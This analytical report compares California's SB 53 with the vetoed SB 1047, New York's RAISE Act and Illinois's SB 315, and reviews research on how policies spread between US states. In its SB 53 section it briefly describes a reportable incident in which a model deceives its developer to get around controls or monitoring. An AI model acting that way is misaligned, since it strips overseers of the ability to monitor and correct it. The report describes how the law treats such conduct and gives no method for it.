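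- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- took contractors out of the whistleblower protections;
- replaced the attorney general's power to update the law's scope with yearly advice to the legislature;
- made developers' assessments of risks from their internal use of models confidential, where the July text would have published them;
- barred cities and counties from regulating frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk.

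The final text also omits the duty to disclose shutdown ability. Its only remaining audit provision requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators and how far those evaluators were involved with each new model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS, noted that this leaves the use of auditors optional.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed that the audits had matched the expert group's emphasis on independent evaluation. That is true in general terms, but the group had something broader in mind. It valued outside evaluators partly because they have no commercial ties to the developer, and it distinguished them from contractors. An auditor hired by the developer falls somewhere between the two. The enacted law omits the group's more specific proposal, the safe harbor for researchers.

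The Assembly passed SB 53 on September 12. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Even after the September cuts, the bill contained far more than the version the Senate had first passed with no votes against.

### What SB 53 kept and dropped

The table compares the final text of SB 1047 with the enacted law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). "Softened" means a provision remained but with a lighter duty or narrower coverage.

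| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (enacted 2025) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | Kept |
| Training cost | More than $100 million | No cost test | Dropped |
| Company revenue | No revenue test | Main duties apply only above $500 million a year | New |
| Safety framework | Written before training, followed and published | Large developers write, follow, publish and review it yearly | Softened |
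| Report on each new model | No public report at release | Basic facts from all frontier developers; risk assessments from large ones | New |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Dropped |
| Shutdown requirement | Yes | No | Dropped |
| Third-party audit | Yearly from 2026 | No | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Softened |
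| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisors | Employees who work on the risk of critical incidents | Softened |
| Harm threshold | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Softened |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the training run's computing cost, then 30% | Up to $1 million per violation | Softened |
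| Risks from internal use | No regular summaries | Summaries to the state, normally every three months | New |
| Customer checks by computing clusters | Yes | No | Dropped |
| Board of Frontier Models | Yes | No | Dropped |
| CalCompute | Planned if funded | Planned if funded | Kept |

Several of the softened provisions changed more than the table shows. SB 1047 could have required a report on the theft of a model's weights before anyone was hurt, but SB 53 requires one only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. However, SB 53 also added a new kind of reportable incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers must report such deception even if it harms no one, unless it occurs during a test designed to provoke it.

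The definition of catastrophic risk also became narrower. The July text covered cyberattacks in which a model assisted. The enacted version covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so it excludes attacks that a person directs with a model's help.

SB 53's penalties are lower than the vetoed bill's but easier to incur. SB 53 penalizes a large developer for failing to publish a required document or to follow its own framework, even when there is no harm or imminent threat. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but the law's civil penalty does not apply to them.

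### Testing the veto message

Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was that it regulated models by cost and computation, which could miss smaller but equally dangerous ones. SB 53 dropped the cost test but otherwise moved further from addressing his objection, because it made the duty to publish a safety framework depend on a company's revenue. A company with $400 million in revenue could train the world's most capable model without having that duty. The legislature acknowledged this gap in the law's findings, which state that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

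Newsom could have insisted on this objection, but he signed the bill. In September, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups had urged lawmakers to focus on "model risk, not developer size", quoting the expert group's warning about company-level thresholds, but they did not persuade lawmakers.

Newsom's worry about a "false sense of security" also went unanswered. If a narrow law can make the public complacent, SB 53, which is narrower and requires no audits, should be at least as likely to do so. Bommasani and colleagues discussed a similar danger, "transparency washing", in which companies disclose information without changing what they do. They thought public disclosure and a plan for using the information would help. SB 53 provides some of this through published frameworks and yearly state summaries of incidents. But Newsom (2025) did not return to the worry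 in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, writing instead that Californians could have "greater confidence" that companies were developing frontier models responsibly.

SB 53 also lacks the distinction Newsom wanted between high-risk and ordinary uses. Developers must list a model's intended uses, but their duties don't depend on those uses. His objection is somewhat weaker against SB 53, though, because he had objected to "stringent standards" for basic functions, and SB 53 sets few standards of any kind. Developers must explain how they handle catastrophic risks, but the law doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable.

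Of the governor's objections, SB 53 best answered the one about evidence, mainly because Newsom had commissioned the evidence himself. The law's findings cite the resulting expert report, and the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) described the bill as "responsive" to its recommendations. But a forecaster in 2024 could not have learned much about specific provisions from this objection, because it depended on a report that nobody had written yet.

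The second bill partly answers the governor's objection about keeping pace with technology. The Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year, and it can propose replacing computation with another measure. But only the legislature can adopt these recommendations, whereas SB 1047 would have let a state agency revise the compute threshold itself. Developers must also review their own frameworks every year, which lets the frameworks' content change without a new law.

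By this count, SB 53 met one of the five objections, partly met another, left two unaddressed and moved in the opposite direction on the most prominent one. Newsom's veto message was a better guide to what he wanted to keep than to what he wanted to change. SB 53 requires large developers to adopt the safety protocols he had called for. Its penalties are enforceable, as he had asked, but they are hardly the "severe consequences" he had mentioned.

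Of the provisions the governor had not specifically criticized, the second bill kept incident reports and whistleblower protection in weaker form and dropped audits, the shutdown requirement and customer checks. His silence about a provision was therefore almost useless for predicting whether it would survive.

### Three explanations

The simplest explanation for this record is that Newsom's public reasons did not decide the veto. If he had considered the compute threshold a fatal flaw, we would not expect him to sign SB 53, which kept it. His decisions make sense if his real concern was the burden on industry, which was much lighter under SB 53.

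But the same facts are compatible with sincere objections. A crude threshold does more damage when it decides who may release a model than when it decides who must publish a document. Newsom could have believed that SB 1047 imposed heavy duties on the wrong companies, and later accepted light duties for a similar set. The expert group made the related argument that a law's obligations should be proportionate to the risk. Newsom's signing message does not settle whether his objections were sincere, because he neither repeated them nor explained why they no longer applied.

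Another possibility is that the expert report replaced the veto message as the guide to what Newsom would accept. The timing supports this, since Wiener waited for the final report before adding the main duties. Newsom called the report a "roadmap", and the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* presented SB 53 as enacting its recommendations. The report also explains some of SB 53's details better than SB 1047 does, including the channel for public incident reports and a few of the September cuts. One of those cuts limited incident reports to a small set of serious harms, which fits the group's advice to start narrowly.

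The report does not explain everything in the bill, though. Whistleblower protection and CalCompute were in the bill before the group published its draft report. Safety frameworks and incident reports were already in SB 1047, so their return is weak evidence of the report's influence. Lawmakers also used the report selectively. Bennett cited its warning about relying on computation alone as a reason to add a revenue test, although it also advised against general measures of company size.

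The third explanation is that opponents determined what was cut. There is direct evidence of this for the September changes, which the committee attributed to opposition concerns. The local newsroom San Francisco Public Press also reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law (Winshell, 2025, *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*).

The trade groups also objected to special whistleblower rules for AI companies and to regular summaries of internal risks, but both stayed in the law. They asked for at least 60 days to correct violations before facing penalties, but the law gives no general period for corrections. Opposition in 2025 cannot directly explain the loss of the shutdown requirement, the release ban, customer checks or the Board of Frontier Models, because Wiener had left them out of the July text. He may have dropped them because of the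 fight over SB 1047. CSIS attributed the loss of the shutdown requirement partly to feedback from AI companies and others.

Opponents' wishes are also hard to separate from the governor's. When Newsom signed the bill, Wiener thanked him for "working with us to refine the legislation". The governor's staff may have asked for some of the same cuts as the trade groups or told Wiener which of the groups' demands to accept. A sponsor who needs the governor's signature also has good reason to consider the objections of opponents the governor listens to.

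The second and third explanations together fit the evidence best. The expert report provided a structure that both Wiener and Newsom could support, and opposition then reduced its requirements. The clearest example is the audit requirement, which was added to the bill with the report as justification and removed two months later to satisfy opponents. Nothing in the veto message suggested either change.

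### What one case can show

SB 53 shows that a successor bill does not have to meet each of the governor's stated objections. It also shows that a major provision can be dropped before the final vote even if a committee added it unanimously, with the sponsor's agreement and expert support. This happened to the audit provision, so a forecaster who was confident in late July that it would stay in the bill would have been wrong by early September.

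One case cannot show how often either of these things happens. This one involved the same sponsor and governor as the original bill, and an expert group that few vetoes produce. When the expert report came out, Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and Newsom presented the report as California's answer. He may have become more willing to sign a frontier AI bill for reasons that had little to do with its text.

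California's other two successful redrafts, on children's chatbots and automated management, followed the governor's objections more closely, possibly because sponsors could meet those objections by removing or narrowing a restriction. To answer his main complaint about SB 1047, Wiener would have had to regulate more companies, which would have created new opponents. If this explanation is right, redrafts should follow objections more closely when sponsors can meet them by cutting than when they have to add something. The idea comes from these three cases, so they can't also test it, and all three ended in a signed law. A fair test would need vetoed bills from other years, including those whose successors failed.

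## What did New York and Illinois take over, and what did they change?

New York and Illinois adopted most of California's SB 53. New York's legislature had first passed a bill closer to the vetoed SB 1047, but Governor Kathy Hochul had most of its text replaced without vetoing it. New York added a shorter deadline for incident reports, a dedicated state office and higher penalties for repeat violations. Illinois adopted several of these additions and also required yearly third-party audits, which legislators had removed from the bills in the other two states.

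### Three versions of New York's RAISE Act

New York Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2025, and Andrew Gounardes sponsored it in the State Senate. In Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmaker set to unveil AI safety bill*, Bores called it "a simplified and streamlined bill" aimed at the same problem as SB 1047. He left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement and exempted universities.

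The first version, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), still had much in common with the vetoed bill. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It would have required developers to have a written safety protocol and a yearly audit, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have protected whistleblowers, including contractors and unpaid advisors.

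The sponsors amended the bill on June 3 and June 9, according to Open States (2025), and both houses passed it on June 12. The amendments removed the audits and the whistleblower protections. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) reported that critics had questioned the cost and effectiveness of audits, and that Bores's office said state labor law already covered most or all of the whistleblower section.

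The June amendments also replaced percentage-based maximum fines with fixed ones. The first version allowed fines of up to 5 percent of what a developer had spent on computing power to train its frontier models for a first violation, and up to 15 percent for later ones. The version that passed set the limits at $10 million and $30 million. The maximums are the same under both versions for a developer that has spent $200 million, so the change raised them for smaller covered developers and lowered them for bigger ones. For a developer that had spent $1 billion, the maximum for a first violation fell from $50 million to $10 million.

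Both versions also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. The first version covered any model distilled from a frontier model, while the June version covered only those that cost more than $5 million to train. This clause partly addressed Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored smaller models. But it applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on frontier models, so a small company that distilled someone else's model would usually not have been covered.

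Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, after agreeing with legislators to amend it. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The table compares the three New York versions with the Illinois law.

| Provision | RAISE as introduced | RAISE as passed in June 2025 | RAISE as amended in 2026 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | Same | More than 10^26 operations | Same as amended RAISE |
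| Distilled models | Covered at any cost | Covered above $5 million | No separate rule | No separate rule |
| Developers with the main duties | More than $100 million spent on training frontier models | Same | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as amended RAISE |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Third-party audit | Yearly | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisors | No | No | Employees who work on the risk of critical incidents |
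| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Same as amended RAISE |
| Deaths or serious injuries in the harm threshold | At least 100 | At least 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of training compute cost | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million | $1 million and $3 million |
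| State body that receives incident reports | Attorney general | Attorney general and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

Every version has the 72-hour deadline, but the amendments greatly narrowed what a developer has to report. Under the June version, the theft of a model's weights counted as an incident if it clearly increased the risk of critical harm. The amended version uses California's definition, which requires death or bodily injury. A forecaster who predicted that the deadline would survive would have been right, but the state will receive far fewer reports than it would have under the original wording.

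The new office is New York's largest addition to the California model. Large developers must file a statement of their owners and contacts with the office every two years, and they share the cost of running it. The office can write regulations and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, according to the amendment text published by the New York State Assembly. New York could therefore tighten some disclosure duties without another bill.

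Summaries of these laws often mix up the versions. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives New York's thresholds as $100 million in compute costs and 100 people, but those numbers come from the June 2025 bill and are not in the amended law. The current penalties of $1 million and $3 million are in the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

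### How Hochul rewrote the bill without a veto

New York's governor can veto a bill, sign it as it stands, or sign it in exchange for a chapter amendment, a second bill that changes the first, as Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023) explains. For the RAISE Act, the process worked like this:

1. The legislature passed the bill on June 12 but did not send it to Hochul right away. By custom, legislators wait until the governor asks for a bill, which gives her months to bargain.
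2. Hochul proposed replacing the bill with a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53, according to City & State New York (2025). She reportedly threatened to veto it otherwise.
3. Bores negotiated a compromise that used the California text but kept some parts of his own bill, including the 72-hour deadline.
4. The legislature delivered the original bill in December, and Hochul signed it. Her approval memo recorded the agreement.
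5. Legislators introduced the agreed changes as a new bill on January 6, 2026. The second chamber passed it on March 11 and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

No law requires legislators to pass the second bill after the governor has signed the first. MultiState noted that no legislature had yet broken such an agreement. A legislature that did could expect the governor to veto more of its bills the next year, since she would have little reason to trust its promises.

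Chapter amendments let the governor make the final offer. In the earlier model of veto bargaining, a legislature that makes the final offer can get a governor whose ideal is 4 to accept a bill just under 8. If the governor makes the final offer, she can insist on 4, because legislators would still prefer that to no law. Under this model, chapter amendments should therefore produce laws closer to the governor's wishes than a new bill after a veto would.

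The RAISE Act fits this prediction fairly well. Hochul got a law based on the California text, with the ban on risky releases removed and penalties cut tenfold. But the final law is stricter in several ways than her first proposal, which was almost identical to SB 53. Legislators also had some bargaining power, perhaps because Hochul did not want to be blamed for killing an AI safety bill.

In her approval memo, Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*). The amendments partly address this by listing ten subjects that a developer's safety framework must cover. Her objection may also explain why they dropped the release ban, which depended on an "unreasonable risk" that the bill never defined. But like the reason in Newsom's veto message, it explains only some of the changes.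 It does not explain the lower penalties, because the original penalties were already specific.

Hochul signed the RAISE Act, so a count of vetoes would miss that she rejected as much of it as some governors reject with a veto. She often changes bills through chapter amendments. MultiState estimated that she had changed roughly one in seven of the bills sent to her, close to the share that Newsom vetoed in 2024. These figures measure different things, but they suggest that comparing veto counts alone would make New York's governor look much more accepting than she is.

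The two-stage process also makes it harder to judge whether a forecast was correct. Counsel Stack's *New York § 1424 (Scope)* (2026) gives March 19, 2026, as the original law's effective date, eight days before Hochul signed the amendments, so New York seems to have had a ban on risky releases on paper for about a week. A forecaster who predicted in June 2025 that New York would enact such a ban could claim to have been right, even though Hochul and the legislature had agreed to remove it before she signed the bill. A forecast about New York should therefore specify that it refers to the law's text after any chapter amendments.

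### What Illinois copied and what it added

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026, according to Levi and colleagues and DLA Piper (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the date as July 7.

Illinois legislators had already introduced a frontier AI bill in early 2025, before Bores introduced his. House Bill 3506, by Representative Daniel Didech, would have required developers to publish a safety protocol and risk assessments, protect whistleblowers and hire an outside auditor every year. It was closer to SB 1047 than the 2026 law is, although both Illinois measures include audits.

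Much of Illinois's 2026 law comes from California. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the text of the bill before final passage, uses the same compute threshold, revenue threshold and definition of catastrophic risk. It also requires a safety framework, a report with each new model, and summaries of risks from internal use. Like California but unlike New York, Illinois protects whistleblowers and bars local governments from regulating frontier models.

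Illinois took other parts from New York, including the 72-hour deadline and the penalties of $1 million and $3 million. It also adopted New York's disclosure statements, down to the requirement to name a "secondary contact" and a "tertiary contact". In both states, private developers must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of the company, while publicly traded ones must list only owners of at least 50 percent.

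Illinois left out some of what New York had added. It gave the work to an existing emergency management agency instead of a new office, and the bill's text gives that agency no general power to write regulations. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each subject in their frameworks, while Illinois uses California's wording and asks only how they "approach" it. Illinois also gives developers until 2028 to publish a framework, although California's law already requires the largest companies to publish one.

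Illinois's main addition is the yearly audit. All three states let developers meet some duties by following an equivalent federal standard, but Illinois accepts a federal standard only if it requires audits at least as strict as the state's, so developers can't avoid the audit by following a weaker standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has this condition. The condition would not preserve the audit requirement if Congress overrode state laws altogether.

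### The audit duty in four bills

The audit requirement shows how a provision can fail repeatedly and still become law. It first failed with Newsom's veto of SB 1047.

Bores included audits in the RAISE Act the following March. It required a large developer to hire a third party every year to "perform an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this section". The requirement would have started when the law took effect or 90 days after a company first qualified as a large developer, whichever was later. The auditor's report had to assess the developer's compliance and internal controls, identify any violations and include the lead auditor's signature. The developer would have published a redacted copy, and the attorney general could have asked for the full report.

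The June amendments removed all of this before the New York legislature voted. In California, Wiener added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July and removed it in September, by which time the requirement had failed three times in two states.

Illinois enacted the audit provision the next year. The Illinois clause shares most of its opening sentence, including the 90-day rule, with the first version of the RAISE Act. It also repeats the New York bill's description of internal controls, including the phrase "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". SB 1047 had contained similar instructions for the auditor, but the 90-day rule makes the New York bill the more likely direct source, even though its sponsors had removed the provision.

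Illinois made the auditor more independent than the early New York text did. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment must not depend on the audit's results. The report must explain the auditor's methods and disclose conflicts of interest. The auditor must also have access to experts in frontier model safety.

In other ways, the Illinois audit is weaker:

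- The auditor judges whether the developer has "substantially complied" and reports material deviations. The New York bill asked for any violations that the auditor identified.
- A developer can restrict how auditors handle sensitive material, for example by requiring them to read it on company premises without making copies.
- The attorney general can ask for the audit report, but the developer may keep permitted redactions in it.

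The audit requirement in Illinois is worded almost the same as the one in the early New York bill, but it creates a much smaller duty because the audited sections differ. In the New York bill, that section included a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, so an auditor would have had to consider whether the developer had obeyed the ban. The corresponding Illinois section has no such ban and mainly requires a developer to publish a framework and follow it, so a company with a weak framework could pass its audit.

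The audit's scope is also unclear. The Illinois bill's text limits the audit to the section on frameworks, transparency reports and risk summaries, which does not cover incident reports or whistleblower protection. But Levi and colleagues describe an audit of compliance with the law's obligations in general.

A forecaster in September 2025 would have had good reason to expect the audit requirement to fail again. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple method for small samples, estimates the chance of success as (s + 1) / (n + 2), where n is the number of attempts and s is the number of successes. Three failures in three attempts give 1/5, or 20 percent. The success in Illinois raised the estimate to 2/6, or about 33 percent. These estimates are only a starting point, because the rule treats the attempts as similar and independent, and these attempts were not. For example, the veto of SB 1047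 rejected a whole bill, while the other two failures were decisions about audits in particular. Without the veto, the September estimate would have been 25 percent.

The audit requirement and the ban on risky releases also failed at different stages. Sponsors twice removed the audit requirement in the legislature to make a bill easier to pass or sign. Legislators in both California and New York passed the ban, but California's governor stopped it with a veto and New York's with a chapter amendment. A forecast should therefore separately estimate the chance that a provision will be in the bill that passes and the chance that it will then survive the governor's decision. If the first is 50 percent and the second is 60 percent, the provision has a 30 percent chance of becoming law.

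### Did each state build on the last?

The states almost certainly copied from each other, because their texts share wording. Each state may start from the strictest existing law and add to it. Or states may use a common text to save effort, while local politics determines how strict the result is.

The first explanation fits some of the changes. Illinois kept New York's shorter deadline, higher penalties and disclosure statements, added audits, and restored the whistleblower protections missing from New York's law. When Bores introduced the RAISE Act, he said AI companies needed to do four things: have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who raise concerns, and disclose major security incidents. New York's final law requires only the first and last, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) pointed out.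 The Illinois law requires all four.

But copying California's law weakened New York's, so the states did not steadily add requirements. New York's legislature passed a bill that was stricter than SB 53 in several ways, and Hochul replaced it with a milder text based on California's law. Illinois also left out New York's rulemaking power and its more demanding description of safety frameworks, and neither state restored the release ban.

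Local circumstances also help explain why audits succeeded in Illinois. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reported that a key participant in the debate had changed its mind and backed the Illinois effort, and that OpenAI had endorsed the states' common framework. The rest of the Illinois bill was probably less controversial because companies were already preparing to comply with nearly identical rules elsewhere. Legislators also had two years between the veto and the Illinois law to work out what an audit should involve.

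States now seem to share a core set of provisions but bargain separately over additions to it. A fourth state that passes a frontier AI law will probably use the 10^26 threshold, the $500 million revenue test and California's definition of catastrophic risk. The three existing laws are less useful for predicting whether it will require audits or protect whistleblowers. New York and Illinois copied the core from California, so the three laws aren't independent evidence for it.

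Some of this copying probably happened through the bills' sponsors. Before New York copied California's successful bill, Bores had openly borrowed from Wiener's failed one and studied the opposition to it. He told Pluribus News that he had removed the most controversial provisions and hoped to win over many of Wiener's critics. He also consulted major AI companies while drafting.

The strongest evidence connecting Illinois to the other two states is the wording of the bills. It shows that whoever drafted SB 315 used text from both states, but not that Didech worked directly with Wiener or Bores. Legislative staff could have found the earlier bills online, or an advocacy group or company could have suggested the same language in more than one state. The difference matters for forecasting because direct contact between sponsors might reveal a new bill before it is published, while copying from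 public texts would not.

A list of enacted laws is too narrow a guide to what another state may copy. In September 2025, no state law required audits of frontier developers, but the first version of the RAISE Act contained a nearly complete audit clause. A forecaster who had tracked deleted provisions would have known that Illinois could copy that clause.

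## What does research say about which states copy a law?

Since 2000, US states have been most likely to adopt a law when other states controlled by the same party already have it. This is the main finding of *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025), a study of 602 state policies. The three enacted frontier AI laws fit this pattern, since all come from states where Democrats hold the governorship and both houses. Research on policy diffusion, or how one government's choices affect whether others adopt the same policy, offers much less evidence about which provisions a copied law will contain.

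### Four reasons to copy

Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, distinguished four mechanisms and tested them on antismoking rules in the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000:

- **Learning:** Officials look at how a policy worked elsewhere, and at the politics of passing it, and adopt it if they think it succeeded.
- **Imitation:** Officials copy a government they want to resemble, without much regard for the policy's results.
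- **Economic competition:** Officials avoid a rule that would drive business to their neighbors, but they are more likely to adopt one if there is a benefit in having the same rules as everyone else.
- **Coercion:** A higher level of government uses money or its own laws to push a lower one toward a policy or away from it.

Shipan and Volden compare learning to avoiding a hot burner after watching someone else touch it, and imitation to jumping off the garage roof because an older brother did. They found evidence of all four mechanisms, with the effect of imitation fading fastest. Larger cities were better at learning and less likely to imitate. Karch (2024) adds in *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* that officials may imitate a state because they think it resembles their own in some relevant way, whether or not the policy succeeded there.

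New York copied California's SB 53 before anyone could know how well it worked. Governor Hochul proposed the California text less than three months after Newsom signed it. Learning about the law's results therefore can't explain the copying, but officials can also learn about politics. *Innovation Choices and Diffusion Patterns* (Clouser McCann 2014) separates information about a policy's effects, such as fewer traffic deaths after a helmet law, from information about its political consequences, such as lost elections after an abortion restriction. By December 2025, Newsom had shown that the governor of a state with a large AI industry could sign a frontier AI law.

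Competition probably also helped the law spread. A company that already has to publish a safety framework in California loses little if New York requires nearly the same document, and it saves money if the two states use the same definitions. Coercion had the opposite effect in Virginia, where the threat of losing federal broadband money gave legislators a reason to drop AI bills.

States may not learn much more from each other's frontier AI laws as time passes. Shipan and Volden (2021) argue in *Why Bad Policies Spread (and Good Ones Don't)* that states need experiments they can observe, time to learn from them, and policymakers with the right incentives and expertise. Without these, states may fall back on the other three mechanisms, which can spread bad policies. Frontier AI laws are hard to learn from because they are meant to prevent rare catastrophes. Ten years without a catastrophe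 could mean that the laws worked or that they were unnecessary. Officials will be able to observe smaller results sooner, such as whether companies file incident reports and what audits cost.

Researchers also struggle to tell diffusion from coincidence. Clouser McCann points out that similar states may adopt a policy around the same time because they face similar pressures, without learning from each other. The shared wording of the frontier AI laws rules out coincidence, but it doesn't show by which mechanism they spread.

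### Estimating the chance of adoption

DellaVigna and Kim used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a state without a given policy adopts it in a given year. Their data cover policies on subjects from gun laws to taxes in the 48 contiguous states, from the 1950s to 2020. For each policy and year, they checked whether the states that had already adopted the policy were unusually similar to each state that had not.

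They measured four kinds of similarity: party control of the state government, the Republican share of the presidential vote, geographic distance, and an index of demographic and economic traits. States are similar in party control if they fall in the same category (unified Democratic, unified Republican or divided). On each of the other three measures, the states similar to a given state are the closest third, or 15 of the other 47.

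The similarity measure runs from −1 to +1. It is the probability that random adoption would have produced fewer adopters among the similar states than there were, minus the probability that it would have produced more. Suppose 16 states have adopted a policy. If five of a state's 15 most similar states are among them, about what chance would produce, the measure is 0.38 − 0.37 = 0.01. If ten are, it is 0.998.

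The model then multiplies each of the four measures by a coefficient, which reflects how strongly that measure predicts adoption, and adds the results. The sum changes the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the probability of adoption divided by the probability of no adoption. The last column of the table shows how a 5 percent yearly chance of adoption, the average in the 2010s, changes if one measure is +1 and the others are 0.

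| Similarity to earlier adopters | Coefficient, 1990s | Coefficient, 2010s | 5% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party control (unified governments) | 0.17 | 0.64 | 9.1% |
| Republican vote share | 0.24 | 0.48 | 7.8% |
| Geography | 0.28 | 0.42 | 7.4% |
| Demographics and economy | 0.28 | 0.20 | 6.0% |

A 5 percent probability of adoption is odds of 0.05 / 0.95, or 0.053. Adjusting for party control multiplies the odds by e^0.64, or about 1.9. The new odds are 0.10, which is a probability of 0.10 / 1.10, or about 9 percent. If vote share also fully favors adoption (+1), the multiplier becomes e^(0.64 + 0.48), or about 3.1, and the probability rises to about 14 percent. If all four measures are +1, it is 23 percent.

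Even a favorable state is therefore unlikely to adopt a typical law in any one year, but the chances accumulate. At 14 percent a year, a state has a 36 percent chance of adopting the law within three years, compared with 14 percent for a state at the 5 percent baseline.

A few adoptions can move the measure a lot. Suppose 15 of the other 47 states share a state's unified Democratic government. If one of them is the only adopter so far, the party measure is 0.68. If three are the only adopters, as with the frontier AI laws, it is 0.97, so a fourth Democratic adopter would add almost nothing to the forecast for a fifth. For a state under unified Republican control, with about half the other states in the same category, three Democratic adoptions put the measure at about −0.9. Based on party control alone, the modeled chance of adoption each year would be about 9 percent for the Democratic state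 and 3 percent for the Republican state.

To show how the pattern changed over time, DellaVigna and Kim simulated the spread of a policy that California introduces in 2000. They ran the simulation 1,000 times with the coefficients of the 1990s and again with those of the 2010s, stopping each run after 20 years or ten adopters. With the 1990s coefficients, the policy spreads mainly through the West, and to some states that resemble California demographically, such as Florida, or politically, such as those in the Northeast. With the 2010s coefficients, it spreads mostly to the Northeast, Oregon and Washington, while nearby Utah and Arizona become less likely to adopt it. New York's early adoption matches the second simulation. Illinois is far from both coasts, but its government is also under unified Democratic control.

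The party effect doesn't seem to come only from voters. DellaVigna and Kim added survey measures of voters' policy views and data on migration between states, using the 33 states with good survey coverage. The coefficient for vote share fell from 0.41 to 0.29, but the coefficient for party control barely changed, from 0.58 to 0.55. Among states with divided governments, adoption by other divided states did not help predict whether a state would adopt a law. A forecaster should therefore drop the party term for a divided state and rely on the other three terms.

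They also found that since 1990, when one party gains control of the governorship and both houses, the yearly chance of adopting a policy that leans its way rises by about 2 percentage points, relative to one that leans the other way. There was no such effect before 1990. Because the effect is so small, it is unsurprising that Virginia's legislature shelved most of its AI bills in 2026, although Democrats had just gained unified control.

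### Why these probabilities are only a starting point

DellaVigna and Kim stress that the hazard model describes correlations and doesn't show that one state's adoption causes another's. For example, a lobbyist working in several states could produce the same pattern. This limitation matters less for forecasting adoption than for explaining it, as long as the pattern continues.

A bigger problem for frontier AI is that the model leaves out any policy that ended with fewer than five adopters. Only three states have adopted frontier AI laws so far, and the total might stop at three or four. Applying the model's estimates to these laws assumes that they will reach five states, so the 5 percent baseline is probably too high.

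The data also record only whether a state adopted a policy, not the text of bills or any bills that failed. New York and Illinois would look identical even though only Illinois requires audits, and a vetoed bill would count the same as no bill. The model can help estimate whether Oregon will pass a frontier AI law, but not whether the law will protect whistleblowers.

The coefficients are also averages across policies that spread in very different ways. States adopted the 2014 expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, largely along party lines. Bans on asking job applicants about their past salaries followed both politics and geography, while a uniform law on transferring property to minors spread with little visible pattern. It is not yet clear which pattern frontier AI laws will follow. Only Democratic states have enacted them, which suggests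 a partisan pattern, but the California Senate passed the first version of SB 53 with no votes against it. The pattern can also change over time. Party control did not predict which states adopted vaccination rules from 1980 onward, but it strongly predicted how states responded to COVID-19.

### Learning from failure

If states learn from each other, a policy's failure in one state should discourage others. *Failures* (Volden 2016) tested this on the welfare-to-work policies that states tried between 1997 and 2002, after Congress overhauled the welfare system. Volden compared pairs of states that had the same policy. If the policy failed in one state, by not getting welfare recipients into jobs or not reducing welfare rolls or poverty, the other was much more likely to abandon it.

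This kind of learning was more common when the two states were ideologically similar and when the second had a more professional legislature, meaning one with better pay, longer sessions and more staff. Volden made a stronger claim in his university's summary, the Batten School's *New Research Confirms States’ Likelihood to Learn From One Another’s Failures*, saying that states learn from failures "only if they have highly professional state legislatures". The study's abstract supports only the weaker claim that professional legislatures learn more. The summary contrasts legislatures that pay almost $100,000 a year with those that pay less than $10,000. It also reports that conservative states did not abandon policies at a significant rate after those policies had failed in liberal states.

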